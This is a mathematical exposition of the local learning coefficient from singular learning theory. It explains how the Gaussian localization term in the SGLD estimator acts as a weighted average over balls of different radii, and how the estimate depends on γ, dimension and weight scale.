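# What a Gaussian localization term makes the learning coefficient estimator measure

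## The learning coefficient and its localized estimator

The learning coefficient measures how degenerate a minimum of a statistical model's loss is, which is roughly how much room there is to move the parameters around the minimum without making the loss noticeably worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameters give the same predictions. The local learning coefficient applies this measure to one trained network. Researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones and averaging the rise in loss, and they have used the estimates to mark stages of learning in small transformers. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, also list applications to Pythia language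 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model of 9 billion.

The sampler has to stay near the trained network, so the estimator usually includes a Gaussian penalty on distance from that network, with a strength γ that the user picks. The definition of the learning coefficient does not include γ, so it is not obvious what the estimate measures.

### The loss and its redundant parameters

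Let w be the vector of all d parameters of a network, and let p(y|x, w) be the probability that the network with those parameters gives to output y on input x. For n training examples (x_i, y_i), the training loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) · Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, w),

the average negative log-probability of the correct outputs. Cross-entropy has this form. So does mean squared error, up to constants, if one reads the network's output as the centre of a Gaussian. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole data distribution instead of a sample. Only L_n is available in practice, but the geometry that the theory describes belongs to L, of which L_n is a noisy copy.

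Many values of w give the same function. For example, if we multiply every weight and bias going into a ReLU hidden unit, which outputs max(0, z), by a positive number and divide every weight coming out by the same number, the network's function doesn't change. Each such unit therefore contributes a curve of parameters along which the loss is constant. A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the predictions respond to small parameter changes, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) points out that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector.

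### Counting low-loss parameters

Pick a minimum w* of L and a closed ball around it, small enough that nothing in the ball has lower loss than w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. If the loss near w* is a parabola in all d directions, this low-loss set is an ellipsoid whose axes have lengths proportional to √ε, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). Watanabe found the law that holds in general, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

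V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0.

The exponent λ, written λ(w*) when the choice of minimum matters, is the local learning coefficient. It is a positive rational number that algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The integer m ≥ 1 is the multiplicity, and c is a positive constant.

Two losses in two parameters serve as the standard pictures. For L = w₁² + w₂² the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε, so λ = 1. That is d/2, the regular value. For L = w₁²·w₂⁴ the loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss set is a cross whose arms thin out away from the centre. A short calculation gives its area inside the square |w₁|, |w₂| ≤ 1 (the shape of the neighbourhood affects only c). At height w₂ the set reaches out to |w₁| = √ε/w₂², or to the edge of the square if that comes first, which happens when |w₂| ≤ ε^(1/4). Integrating over w₂,

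V(ε) = 4·[ε^(1/4) + √ε·(ε^(−1/4) − 1)] = 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2).

The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has area 0.0003, while the cross has area 0.76 within a square of area 4. A multiplicity above 1 appears when two directions tie for the smallest exponent. For L = w₁²·w₂², the same integration gives 4·√ε·(1 + ½·log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Second derivatives alone do not determine the learning coefficient. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) compares w₁²·w₂⁴ with w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. Both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2, respectively.

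When the loss is, in suitable coordinates, a sum of d′ squares and does not depend on the other directions, λ = d′/2, so 2λ is the number of parameters that the data determine. If a fourth power replaces one of the squares, that direction adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of bits. For small ε and m = 1, specifying a parameter within the tolerated error takes λ more bits each time that error is halved.

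The same law applies to the whole parameter space if we measure the volume of all parameters whose loss is within ε of the global minimum. The exponent is then the global learning coefficient. Furman and Lau (2024) note in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that it equals the smallest local coefficient among the global minima. The two pictures show why, since a region of volume ε^(1/4) is much larger than one of volume ε when ε is small.

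### Free energy and the WBIC

The exponent matters to Bayesian statisticians because it controls how well a model as a whole accounts for the data. With a prior density φ(w), the free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) · φ(w) dw,

and a lower value means that the model, averaged over its prior, gave the training data higher probability. In Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, the expansion for large n reads

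F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + O_p(1),

where w₀ minimizes the population loss, λ is the global coefficient, and the last term is random but stays bounded. For a regular model λ = d/2, which gives the familiar Bayesian information criterion. The version for a small ball around w* has the same form, with w* in place of w₀ and the local λ(w*) in place of the global one.

The λ·log n term follows from the volume law in one line, if one ignores the noise in L_n and takes m = 1 and a flat prior. Write s for the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). The volume of parameters with excess loss between s and s + ds is c·λ·s^(λ−1) ds, so the integral becomes

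c·λ · ∫ s^(λ−1) · e^(−ns) ds = c·Γ(λ+1) · n^(−λ),

and minus its logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant. Most of the work in Watanabe's proofs goes into showing that the noise does no damage at this order.

The same substitution gives a way to measure λ. If we replace n in the exponent with a general scale t, the excess loss s has a density proportional to s^(λ−1)·e^(−ts), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. So λ is t times the mean excess loss, which we can estimate by averaging the loss over samples, without computing the free energy.

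The samples come from a tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nβ·L_n(w)), where β is the inverse temperature and t = nβ. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, β = 0 gives the prior, and values between them give a flattened posterior. Murfet and colleagues describe the result in terms of temperature, with the mean of n·L_n rising by about λ for each unit increase in the temperature 1/β.

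In his 2012 paper, Watanabe wanted to estimate the free energy, which is hard to compute because it is an integral over the whole parameter space. He defines F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ·L_n)·φ dw. Its derivative in β is the tempered average E^β[n·L_n], and F(0) = 0, so the free energy F_n = F(1) is the mean of those averages over β between 0 and 1. The averages fall as β grows, so exactly one value β* gives an average equal to the free energy. Equating the approximation for the average, n·L_n(w₀) + λ/β, with the one for the free energy, n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n, gives β* ≈ 1/log n whatever λ is. The average of n·L_n at β = 1/log n is called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC.

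The main theorem covers any β = β₀/log n with β₀ constant:

E^β[n·L_n] = n·L_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n·√(λ/(2β)) + O_p(1),

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero over datasets. Subtract n·L_n(w₀), multiply by β, and what remains is λ with an error that shrinks in general only like 1/√(log n). For a million examples √(log n) is about 3.7, so the promise about large n is a rather weak one at any realistic n.

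### The localized posterior and the estimator

The WBIC concerns the whole parameter space, and a sampler for it would have to find and weigh all the best minima of a network. Lau and colleagues wanted the coefficient of one minimum, the one that training had reached. In principle that calls for sampling inside a small ball around w*. A hard wall is awkward for samplers that follow gradients, so they put a Gaussian factor in its place. The resulting localized posterior is

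p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

The first term in the exponent is the tempered loss. Its multiplier t = nβ, the sampling scale, determines how small a rise in loss noticeably lowers the probability, and excess losses well above λ/t are rare. The second term penalizes squared distance from w*. On its own, this term would give a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in each direction. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a 2025 paper that estimates the coefficient in transformers, calls γ the localization strength. Furman and Lau write the penalty without the ½, so a γ of 1 in their formula is a γ of 2 here.

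The estimator is the gamma-distribution identity with this distribution in the role of the tempered posterior:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ),

where E averages over the localized posterior. If typical displacements near w* barely raise the loss, λ̂ is small. Lau and colleagues fixed β at 1/log n, which for a million examples makes t about 72,000. Later users often choose other temperatures because the sampler behaves better there, as Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, explain, and they justify the choice by the constant β₀ in Watanabe's theorem.

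Sampling uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. The chain starts at w* and repeats

w_(k+1) = w_k − (ε/2)·[ nβ·∇L_B(w_k) + γ·(w_k − w*) ] + √ε·ξ_k.

Here L_B is the loss on a random minibatch, and ξ_k is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. The letter ε now stands for the step size rather than the tolerance in the volume law; both uses are standard. The loss gradient moves the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them towards w* like a spring, and the noise spreads them out. The estimator replaces E[L_n(w)] with the average loss over the steps that remain after an initial stretch is discarded.

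With exact gradients, infinitesimal steps and unlimited time, the chain would visit each region in proportion to its probability under p(w). Real runs meet none of these conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, survey the convergence theorems for such samplers and find that they typically assume limits on how fast the gradient grows. Even deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, break this assumption, because with N layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore support the method with empirical evidence.

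### Which number comes out

The definition of λ(w*) uses a ball and the limit ε → 0, while the estimator uses a Gaussian, a finite t and a finite run. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the Gaussian departs from the theory, because Watanabe's theorem assumes a compact parameter set and the Gaussian gives some weight to every parameter, however distant.

In the best-known test, Lau and colleagues ran the estimator with γ = 1 on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely tracked theoretical values that Aoyagi had derived. Those values are global coefficients. Lau and colleagues expected the local coefficients at their randomly chosen minima to be about the same, but said they did not know this for certain. The close match between estimates and theory is good evidence that the method measures something real, but it does not show whether the method measures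 the local coefficient or the global one.

Other results show that γ matters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that, for a single trained model with only the sampler's settings changed, the estimate varied log-linearly with γ at each of several step sizes. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard localization let the samples move each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples' positions depended almost entirely on the prior rather than the loss. Lau and colleagues warn that a small γ can let the chain move to regions of lower loss and return a negative estimate, and that a large γ can overwhelm the loss gradient.

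λ̂ could measure any of three quantities. The first is the local coefficient λ(w*), which is what users want and what Lau and colleagues conjecture it measures for suitable γ. The second is the global learning coefficient, since a Gaussian never quite excludes a better or more degenerate minimum elsewhere, and more data can magnify even a small advantage. The third is a quantity that depends on γ and t as well as on the loss, and need not equal either coefficient. For a related estimator based on the variance of the loss, Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, distinguishes the finite-scale value, which exact sampling would give at fixed t and fixed localization, from the limit as t grows. A chain of finite length may not reach even the finite-scale value.

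## The definition by a small ball

A ball around w* that contains no point of lower loss can still be too large to define the local learning coefficient. Suppose the minima near w* form a connected valley with a flat floor, and the valley gets much wider somewhere along its length. A ball that reaches the wide part has the exponent of the wide part, even if its centre is in the narrow part. An exact definition therefore needs either a condition on the other minima in the ball or a limit as the radius shrinks, and published definitions differ on this.

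### Volume, zeta function and exponent

To keep track of the radius, write B_r for the closed ball of radius r around w*, still small enough that it contains no point of lower loss, and K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss. The volume function is then

V_r(ε) = volume of { w in B_r : K(w) < ε }.

If L is analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point, V_r(ε) follows the volume law, and its exponent is

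λ_r = lim log V_r(ε) / log ε  as ε → 0.

The constant in the volume law doesn't affect this limit, but its effect on the quotient fades slowly as ε shrinks. Making the volume ten times larger still shifts the quotient by 1/4 at ε = 0.0001. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025), a paper on the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, instead uses log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a for a fixed a between 0 and 1, so that the constant cancels before the limit is taken.

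An equivalent definition uses the zeta function of the ball,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z dw over B_r.

This integral converges when z is positive, and it extends to a function on the whole complex plane with isolated poles, points where it becomes infinite. The largest pole lies at z = −λ_r, and its order is the multiplicity m. To see why, take m = 1 and recall that the volume at excess loss s has a density proportional to s^(λ−1). The integral of s^z·s^(λ−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/(z + λ). For K = w₁²·w₂⁴ on the square |w₁|, |w₂| ≤ 1 we can do the whole integral:

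ζ(z) = 4 / ((2z + 1)(4z + 1)).

The poles are −1/4 and −1/2, which match the two powers in the exact area 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2). The larger pole gives λ = 1/4.

Most losses are not products of powers like this one, but a change of coordinates can always make them so, by Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. Near a minimum, finitely many coordinate charts suffice. In each chart, K is a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j), and the volume factor of the coordinate change is a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j) times a positive function. The zeta function has the same kind of poles as in the example, and λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all charts and all coordinates with k_j > 0. For K = w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁·u₂ gives K = u₁²·(1 + u₂²) with volume factor |u₁|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected.

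If we use only the charts that cover a single minimizer P, the same recipe gives the RLCT at P, written λ(P). *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) defines the local coefficient this way for a model of test answers. This definition applies at every minimizer and does not use a ball.

### The condition on nearby minimizers

The exponent of a ball is the smallest RLCT among the minimizers in it, for the same reason that the global coefficient is the smallest local one. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves this for compact sets by covering the set with finitely many small pieces. If the ball contains a minimizer more degenerate than w*, then λ_r is that minimizer's coefficient (or close to it, if the minimizer is on the ball's boundary) and does not measure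 the coefficient at w*.

Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) ruled this out by assumption in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of the paper that introduced the local coefficient. They required λ(w*) ≤ λ(P) for every P in the ball with L(P) = L(w*), so that w* is at least as degenerate as any nearby minimizer. In the current version, the definition in the main text requires only that no point in the ball have lower loss than w*. Lau and colleagues restore the extra condition in an appendix, where they derive the free energy of the ball.

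The derivation needs this condition. The coefficient of log n in the free energy of a ball is the exponent of the whole ball, so without the condition the expansion holds with λ_r, which may be smaller than λ(w*). The mean excess loss under a posterior restricted to the ball also depends on λ_r. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026), an economics paper about how people choose between explanations that fit their data equally well, proves that as data accumulate, such a posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest local coefficient. Between two minimizers with coefficients λ₁ < λ₂, the odds in favour of the first grow like n^(λ₂−λ₁), up to logarithmic factors. In a ball that violates the condition, the posterior therefore concentrates away from the centre.

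Both versions of the paper by Lau and colleagues also assume relatively finite variance, which keeps the sampling noise in the loss small wherever the excess loss is small. They find it unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data. The volume definition doesn't depend on it, since it involves only the population loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning. Its free energy formula holds at every local minimum when it uses the population regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return), but when the regret is estimated from data, one has to check the variance condition at any degenerate local minimum that is not also global. So λ(w*) can be well defined at a trained network even if nobody has verified that the theorem connecting it to data holds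 there.

### How the exponent depends on the radius

The other way to exclude more degenerate neighbours is to shrink the ball. This works because λ_r can only fall or stay equal as r grows, which takes two lines to prove:

If r < r′, then B_r lies inside B_r′, so V_r(ε) ≤ V_r′(ε).

Taking logarithms and dividing by log ε, which is negative for ε < 1, reverses the inequality: λ_r ≥ λ_r′.

As r shrinks, then, λ_r rises or stays equal. It can't rise forever. Near a minimum in the interior of the parameter space, a smooth loss grows at most quadratically with distance, so the low-loss set contains a ball of radius proportional to √ε, and λ_r ≤ d/2. Hence the limit exists:

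λ(w*) = lim λ_r as r → 0, which is also the largest value that λ_r takes.

Jin gives the monotonicity argument and takes this limit as the definition. Elliott and colleagues also write λ(w*) as a limit over shrinking balls, and define the coefficient of a region as the infimum of the RLCTs at its points.

Jin also proves that the local coefficient is lower semicontinuous on the set of minimizers, which means that it can be suddenly lower at a point than at nearby minimizers, but not suddenly higher. Let P be a minimizer within r/2 of w*. The ball of radius r/2 around P lies inside B_r, so its exponent is at least λ_r, and λ(P) is at least that exponent. Since λ_r tends to λ(w*) as r shrinks, the limit inferior of λ(P) as P approaches w* is at least λ(w*).

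For analytic losses, the extra condition of Lau and colleagues restricts only the radius, since any local minimum w* satisfies it once r is small enough. A resolution near w* has finitely many charts, so λ(P) takes only finitely many values there. By lower semicontinuity, every minimizer P close enough to w* then has λ(P) ≥ λ(w*). When the ball contains only such minimizers, λ_r equals λ(w*) exactly.

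### A minimum at distance b from a more degenerate one

Suppose again that K = w₁²·w₂⁴, but with w* at (0, b), where b > 0. K is zero on both axes and never negative, so a ball of any radius around w* satisfies the requirement that no point in it have lower loss than w*.

If r < b, every point of the ball has w₂ ≥ b − r > 0. The low-loss set is a thin strip around the vertical axis, with half-width √ε/w₂² at height w₂. For small ε its area is

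V_r(ε) ≈ ∫ 2√ε/w₂² dw₂ from b − r to b + r = 4r·√ε / (b² − r²),

and λ_r = 1/2. The constant grows without bound as r approaches b, which is a sign that this power of ε is about to fail.

If r > b, the ball also contains a segment of the horizontal axis, |w₁| ≤ a with a = √(r² − b²). Around that segment the low-loss set has half-height ε^(1/4)/√|w₁|, so

V_r(ε) ≈ ∫ 2·ε^(1/4)/√|w₁| dw₁ from −a to a = 8·√a·ε^(1/4),

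and λ_r = 1/4. With b = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the low-loss area is about 0.00027 in the ball of radius 0.5 and about 0.084 in the ball of radius 1.5.

The local coefficient at (0, b) is 1/2 for every positive b and 1/4 at b = 0. If b is 0.001, the ball gives the right answer only if its radius is less than 0.001. Hennick and De Baerdemacker keep r fixed and take a limit only in ε, so their formula gives 1/2 or 1/4 at the same point, depending on r. No barrier separates (0, b) from the origin, as one would if the origin were a separate minimum. A Gaussian has no edge, so it always gives the origin some weight.

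Neural networks have the same kind of geometry. Jin considers a network with one hidden unit that predicts v·tanh(w·x) from p input features, with p at least 3, when the true outputs are pure noise around zero. The network is right whenever v = 0 or w = 0. At typical points with v = 0, the data determine only one number, and Jin finds a coefficient of 1/2. At points with w = 0 and v ≠ 0, the data determine all p input weights, and the coefficient is p/2. Suppose w* is (v₀, 0), where the output weight is v₀ and the input weights are zero. By the argument above, a ball of radius less than |v₀| has exponent p/2, which is 50 with 100 input features, and a larger ball has exponent 1/2.

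### Minimizers on the edge of the ball

At r = b the origin lies exactly on the edge of the ball around (0, b), and the exponent is neither 1/2 nor 1/4. Near the origin the ball is approximately the region w₂ ≥ w₁²/(2b). At height w₂, a low-loss point must satisfy both |w₁| < √(2b·w₂), to be in the ball, and |w₁| < √ε/w₂². The two bounds cross at w₂ = (ε/2b)^(1/5). Integrating the smaller of them on each side of the crossing gives

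V_b(ε) ≈ (10/3)·(2b)^(1/5)·ε^(3/10),

so λ_b = 3/10. The curved edge cuts off most of the horizontal arm of the cross, but it leaves enough of the area near the origin to bring the exponent below 1/2.

Lin uses the function x·y², whose square is the K used here, to show that the threshold at a boundary point depends on the shape of the boundary. Lin's integral gives a threshold of 2/3 over the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 over the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x. Squaring a function halves its thresholds, so the values for K are 1/3 and 1/4. The wedge with the lower threshold contains part of the horizontal axis, along which K is flattest, while the other wedge touches that axis only at the corner. Lin also proves that a boundary can never lower a threshold, because removing part of a neighbourhood can only reduce the volume.

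For the infimum formula of Elliott and colleagues to give the right exponent here, the infimum has to include the edge points, with the thresholds they have as edge points. Every minimizer strictly inside the ball of radius b has coefficient 1/2, so the infimum over the open ball is 1/2, but the volume exponent is 3/10. This does not affect λ(w*), since w* is at the centre and a slightly smaller ball excludes the origin.

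A boundary of the parameter space itself can change λ, because shrinking the ball does not remove it. Suppose a constraint keeps a single weight w nonnegative and the best value is w = 0. The loss may then rise linearly, K = w, which gives V(ε) = ε and λ = 1, twice the value for a parabola. Jin's parameter sets have boundaries, so the general upper bound in that paper is d, whereas an interior minimum would allow d/2.

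### Priors and changes of coordinates

Weighting the volume by a prior density φ that is continuous and positive on the ball changes neither the exponent nor the multiplicity. Such a φ lies between two positive constants on the ball, so the weighted volume lies between the same constants times V_r(ε). For the limit r → 0, φ only needs to be continuous and positive at w*. A prior that vanishes at w* can change the exponent. For example, with K = w² in one dimension and a prior proportional to w², the weighted volume is proportional to ε^(3/2), so the exponent is 3/2 instead of 1/2.

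A similar argument covers changes of coordinates. Suppose a smooth map with a smooth inverse carries one parameterization of a model to another, with equal losses at corresponding points. Near w*, the map multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so Lau and colleagues conclude that a region and its image have the same exponent. A definition that uses balls needs one more step, which Jin supplies, because the image of a ball is usually not a ball. Near w*, the map stretches or shrinks distances by at most some factor ℓ, so the image of a ball of radius r contains the ball of radius r/ℓ and lies inside the ball of radius ℓ·r. The image's exponent therefore lies between the exponents of those two balls, which both tend to λ(w*) as r goes to 0.

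The invariance fails when r is fixed. In the example, let u₂ = w₂/10, so that w* moves to (0, b/10). A ball of radius b/2 around w* had exponent 1/2 in the old coordinates. In the new coordinates, a ball of the same radius contains the origin and has exponent 1/4. Rescaling ReLU hidden units is a change of coordinates of this kind, and it leaves the network's function unchanged. The rescaled copies all have the same λ(w*), but a fixed radius may be small enough for some and too large for others. Lau and colleagues point out that Hessian-based measures of flatness are not invariant under this rescaling, and neither is the volume V(ε) at any fixed ε.

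The inverse has to be smooth too. Substituting w = u³ turns K = w² into u⁶ and lowers the coefficient from 1/2 to 1/6, although the model can still express the same functions. Lau and colleagues use a similar effect to show that λ measures complexity only relative to a parameterization. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and predicts w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has coefficient 1/2, and the lookup table has coefficient 1/16.

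## The Gaussian term as an average over balls

A Gaussian is exactly a weighted average of balls of all radii, and λ̂ is a weighted average of the estimates that those balls would give. Lau and colleagues describe the connection more loosely, calling the Gaussian a surrogate for restricting the integral to a small ball and treating its free energy as a proxy for the ball's.

### Replacing the wall

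A hard wall contributes nothing to the gradient inside the ball, so Langevin steps can cross it, and the user has to reject or reflect every step that does. In high dimensions this would happen constantly, because points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r in d dimensions lie on average only r/(d+1) from the wall. For a million parameters, that is about a millionth of the radius. The Gaussian avoids this problem because its pull acts everywhere. Elliott and colleagues also replace the "sharp cutoff" with a Gaussian in reinforcement learning, and specify its variance σ², which is 1/γ.

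The notation for this step is easy to misread because Lau and colleagues use γ both for the radius of the ball B_γ(w*) and for the inverse variance in the Gaussian factor exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²). Raising γ from 1 to 100 makes the ball a hundred times wider but the Gaussian ten times narrower. Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, also uses both meanings, a few lines apart. Cai avoids the ambiguity by specifying the Gaussian's standard deviation h, so that γ = 1/h². Ji and colleagues do the same with r, so that γ = 1/r².

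### The identity

Let ρ = ‖w − w*‖. The derivative of −exp(−γs²/2) with respect to s is γ·s·exp(−γs²/2), so

exp(−γρ²/2) = ∫ γ·s·exp(−γs²/2) ds from ρ to ∞.

A radius s contributes to this integral only if s ≥ ρ, that is, if w lies in B_s, the ball of radius s around w*. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted average, over all positive radii, of the function that equals 1 inside B_s and 0 outside, with weights γ·s·exp(−γs²/2) that integrate to 1. Other penalties on distance correspond to other weights. *On shrinkage estimation of a spherically symmetric distribution for balanced loss functions* (2021) notes that mixtures of uniform distributions on balls give every spherically symmetric distribution with a single peak.

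To bring in the loss, write K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w*) and define two partition functions, the integrals that normalize the two kinds of posterior:

Z_s(t) = ∫ exp(−t·K_n(w)) dw over B_s,

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−t·K_n(w) − γρ²/2) dw over all parameters.

Substituting the identity into Z(t) and integrating over w first gives

Z(t) = ∫ γ·s·exp(−γs²/2)·Z_s(t) ds from 0 to ∞.

The Gaussian partition function is thus an average of hard-ball partition functions. Differentiating −log Z(t) with respect to t gives the mean of K_n under the localized posterior, so λ̂ = −t·Z′(t)/Z(t). In the same way, −t·Z_s′(t)/Z_s(t) is λ̂_s, the estimate from a posterior restricted to the ball of radius s. Differentiating under the integral then gives

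λ̂ = ∫ ω(s)·λ̂_s ds, where ω(s) is proportional to γ·s·exp(−γs²/2)·Z_s(t) and integrates to 1.

This holds for every t and γ at which Z(t) is finite, as long as the sampling is exact. It needs no assumption about the shape of the loss.

A single parameter with K_n = w² illustrates the average. Hard balls of radius 0.5/√t, 1/√t and 2/√t give estimates of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.48, and very large balls give 1/2, the learning coefficient. In the smallest balls the loss hardly rises before the boundary, so the estimate is close to zero. The Gaussian term gives λ̂ = t/(2t + γ). At γ = 2t this is 1/4, and integrating ω(s)·λ̂_s gives the same value. A large γ lowers the estimate here because it shifts the weight to small balls, where the loss has little effect.

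If we draw w from the localized posterior, at distance ρ from w*, and then draw a radius s ≥ ρ with density proportional to γ·s·exp(−γs²/2), the resulting radii have density ω(s). The difference s² − ρ² is exponentially distributed with mean 2/γ, so the mean of s² is E[ρ²] + 2/γ. Anyone running the estimator can therefore find out which balls it averages over by recording how far the samples are from w*.

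### No radius has zero weight

Without the factor Z_s(t), the radii beyond some R have total weight exp(−γR²/2), which is about 2·10⁻²² for γ = 1 and R = 10. Z_s(t) never decreases as s grows, so it can only shift the weight towards larger balls. Cai therefore reads the result as a local coefficient only if the distribution stays concentrated in the intended region as t grows.

Ji and colleagues keep the Gaussian but bring back a hard limit by setting the probability to zero outside an explicit region U. They choose U so that the model's predictions are preserved inside it. In the average over balls, each Z_s(t) then covers only the part of B_s inside U, so it stops growing once the ball contains all of U, although larger radii still have some weight.

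### The effective radius in high dimension

Suppose the loss leaves q directions free and holds the others close to w*. (Whether a direction counts as free depends on its curvature compared with γ/t, as the next section explains.) Z_s(t) then grows like s^q, so

ω(s) is proportional to s^(q+1)·exp(−γs²/2).

The derivative of the logarithm is zero at s = √((q+1)/γ), which is where the weight peaks. The second derivative there is −2γ, so the peak has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2γ). With γ = 1 and a million free directions, the weight is concentrated at a radius of 1,000, give or take 0.7. In high dimension the average over balls is therefore practically a single ball, and the Gaussian is a rather good surrogate for it. But the radius of that ball is about √(q/γ), not 1/√γ. For a radius of 1 with a million free directions, γ has to be a million.

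Gaussians usually behave this way in many dimensions. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) describes a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of d directions as looking much like a thin shell of radius σ√d. The distance of 1,000 comes from a million displacements of about 1 each. A neighbouring minimum 100 units away along one axis is well inside the ball, but samples hardly ever come near it because the displacement along any single axis has a standard deviation of only 1. Uniform samples from a hard ball of radius 1,000 would hardly ever come near it either. A neighbour inside the effective ball can therefore have almost no influence on the estimate at a given t.

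The mean squared distance follows from an integration by parts. For any distribution proportional to exp(−U) that decays fast enough, the mean of (w − w*)·∇U is d. Taking U = t·L_n + γρ²/2 gives

γ·E[ρ²] = d − t·E[(w − w*)·∇L_n(w)].

If the loss is quadratic around w*, then (w − w*)·∇L_n is twice the excess loss, and E[ρ²] = (d − 2λ̂)/γ. When the estimate is small and the network is large, the samples are therefore about √(d/γ) from w*.

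Barajas-Solano used a network with 20,601 parameters to approximate the solution of a heat equation. With γ = 1 and the No-U-Turn Sampler, a method that adapts its trajectory lengths, the learning coefficient estimate was about 9.5 for three batch sizes, two learning rates and several random initializations. The quadratic formula gives a typical distance of √20,582, or about 143. A loss that rises faster than quadratically would barely change this distance, because the estimate is so small compared with the parameter count.

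Barajas-Solano concludes from the agreement that all the training runs ended in the same very flat region. But at this γ, each weight in a typical sample is about 1 away from its trained value. If most of the trained weights are much smaller than that, as is common in layers of 50 units, the sampled weights are mostly noise, and the sampled networks look much alike whatever the centre was. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about where the training runs ended.

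Other published settings also imply large radii. In the largest deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues tested, γ = 1 allows a radius of up to 10,000. For a network with 1.9 million parameters trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, they used γ = 100, which allows a radius of about 137. These radii apply to exact sampling, and a short run may not spread that far.

### Dependence on the scale of the weights

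Whether a distance of 143 is large depends on the size of the weights. The limit that defines λ(w*) does not depend on the units of the parameters, but the ball at finite γ does. If we multiply every parameter by 10 and adjust the model so that it computes the same function, we have to divide γ by 100 to get the same estimate.

If we multiply the first layer of a ReLU network by α and divide the second layer's weights by α, a displacement of the original first layer becomes α times longer, and a displacement of the original second layer's weights becomes α times shorter. Estimating at the rescaled network with strength γ is therefore the same as estimating at the original network with strength γ·α² on the first layer and γ/α² on the second. For α = 10, the first strength is 10,000 times the second.

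One hidden unit is enough to show the effect. Let the network output v·max(0, u·x) for positive inputs x, let the correct output be x, and scale the loss so that the excess is (uv − 1)². Every minimum with uv = 1 and u > 0 gives the same function and has a learning coefficient of 1/2. Close to such a minimum, the excess loss is A·y², where y is the displacement in the steep direction and A = u² + v², so

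λ̂ ≈ t·A/(2t·A + γ).

At t = 1,000 and γ = 10,000, the estimate is 0.14 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1). With γ = 1, both estimates round to 0.50. The estimate thus depends strongly on scale when the Gaussian competes with the loss in the directions that the data determine, and negligibly when the loss dominates there.

Lau and colleagues tested whether the estimator is invariant to this kind of rescaling. They took small feedforward ReLU networks of several sizes, rescaled two adjacent layers by α, and varied α over eight orders of magnitude. Rescaling makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so the ordinary sampler would need prohibitively small steps. They therefore multiplied the drift by a fixed diagonal matrix (a preconditioner), which they set by hand. Its entries were α² for the first layer's weights and biases, 1/α² for the second layer's weights, and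 1 for everything else. They computed the estimate from the loss on the full dataset instead of minibatches. The estimate stayed constant as α varied, up to statistical error, with small error bars across repeated runs. Lau and colleagues present this as a check of one easy case, and note that in practice the sampler would have to learn the matrix.

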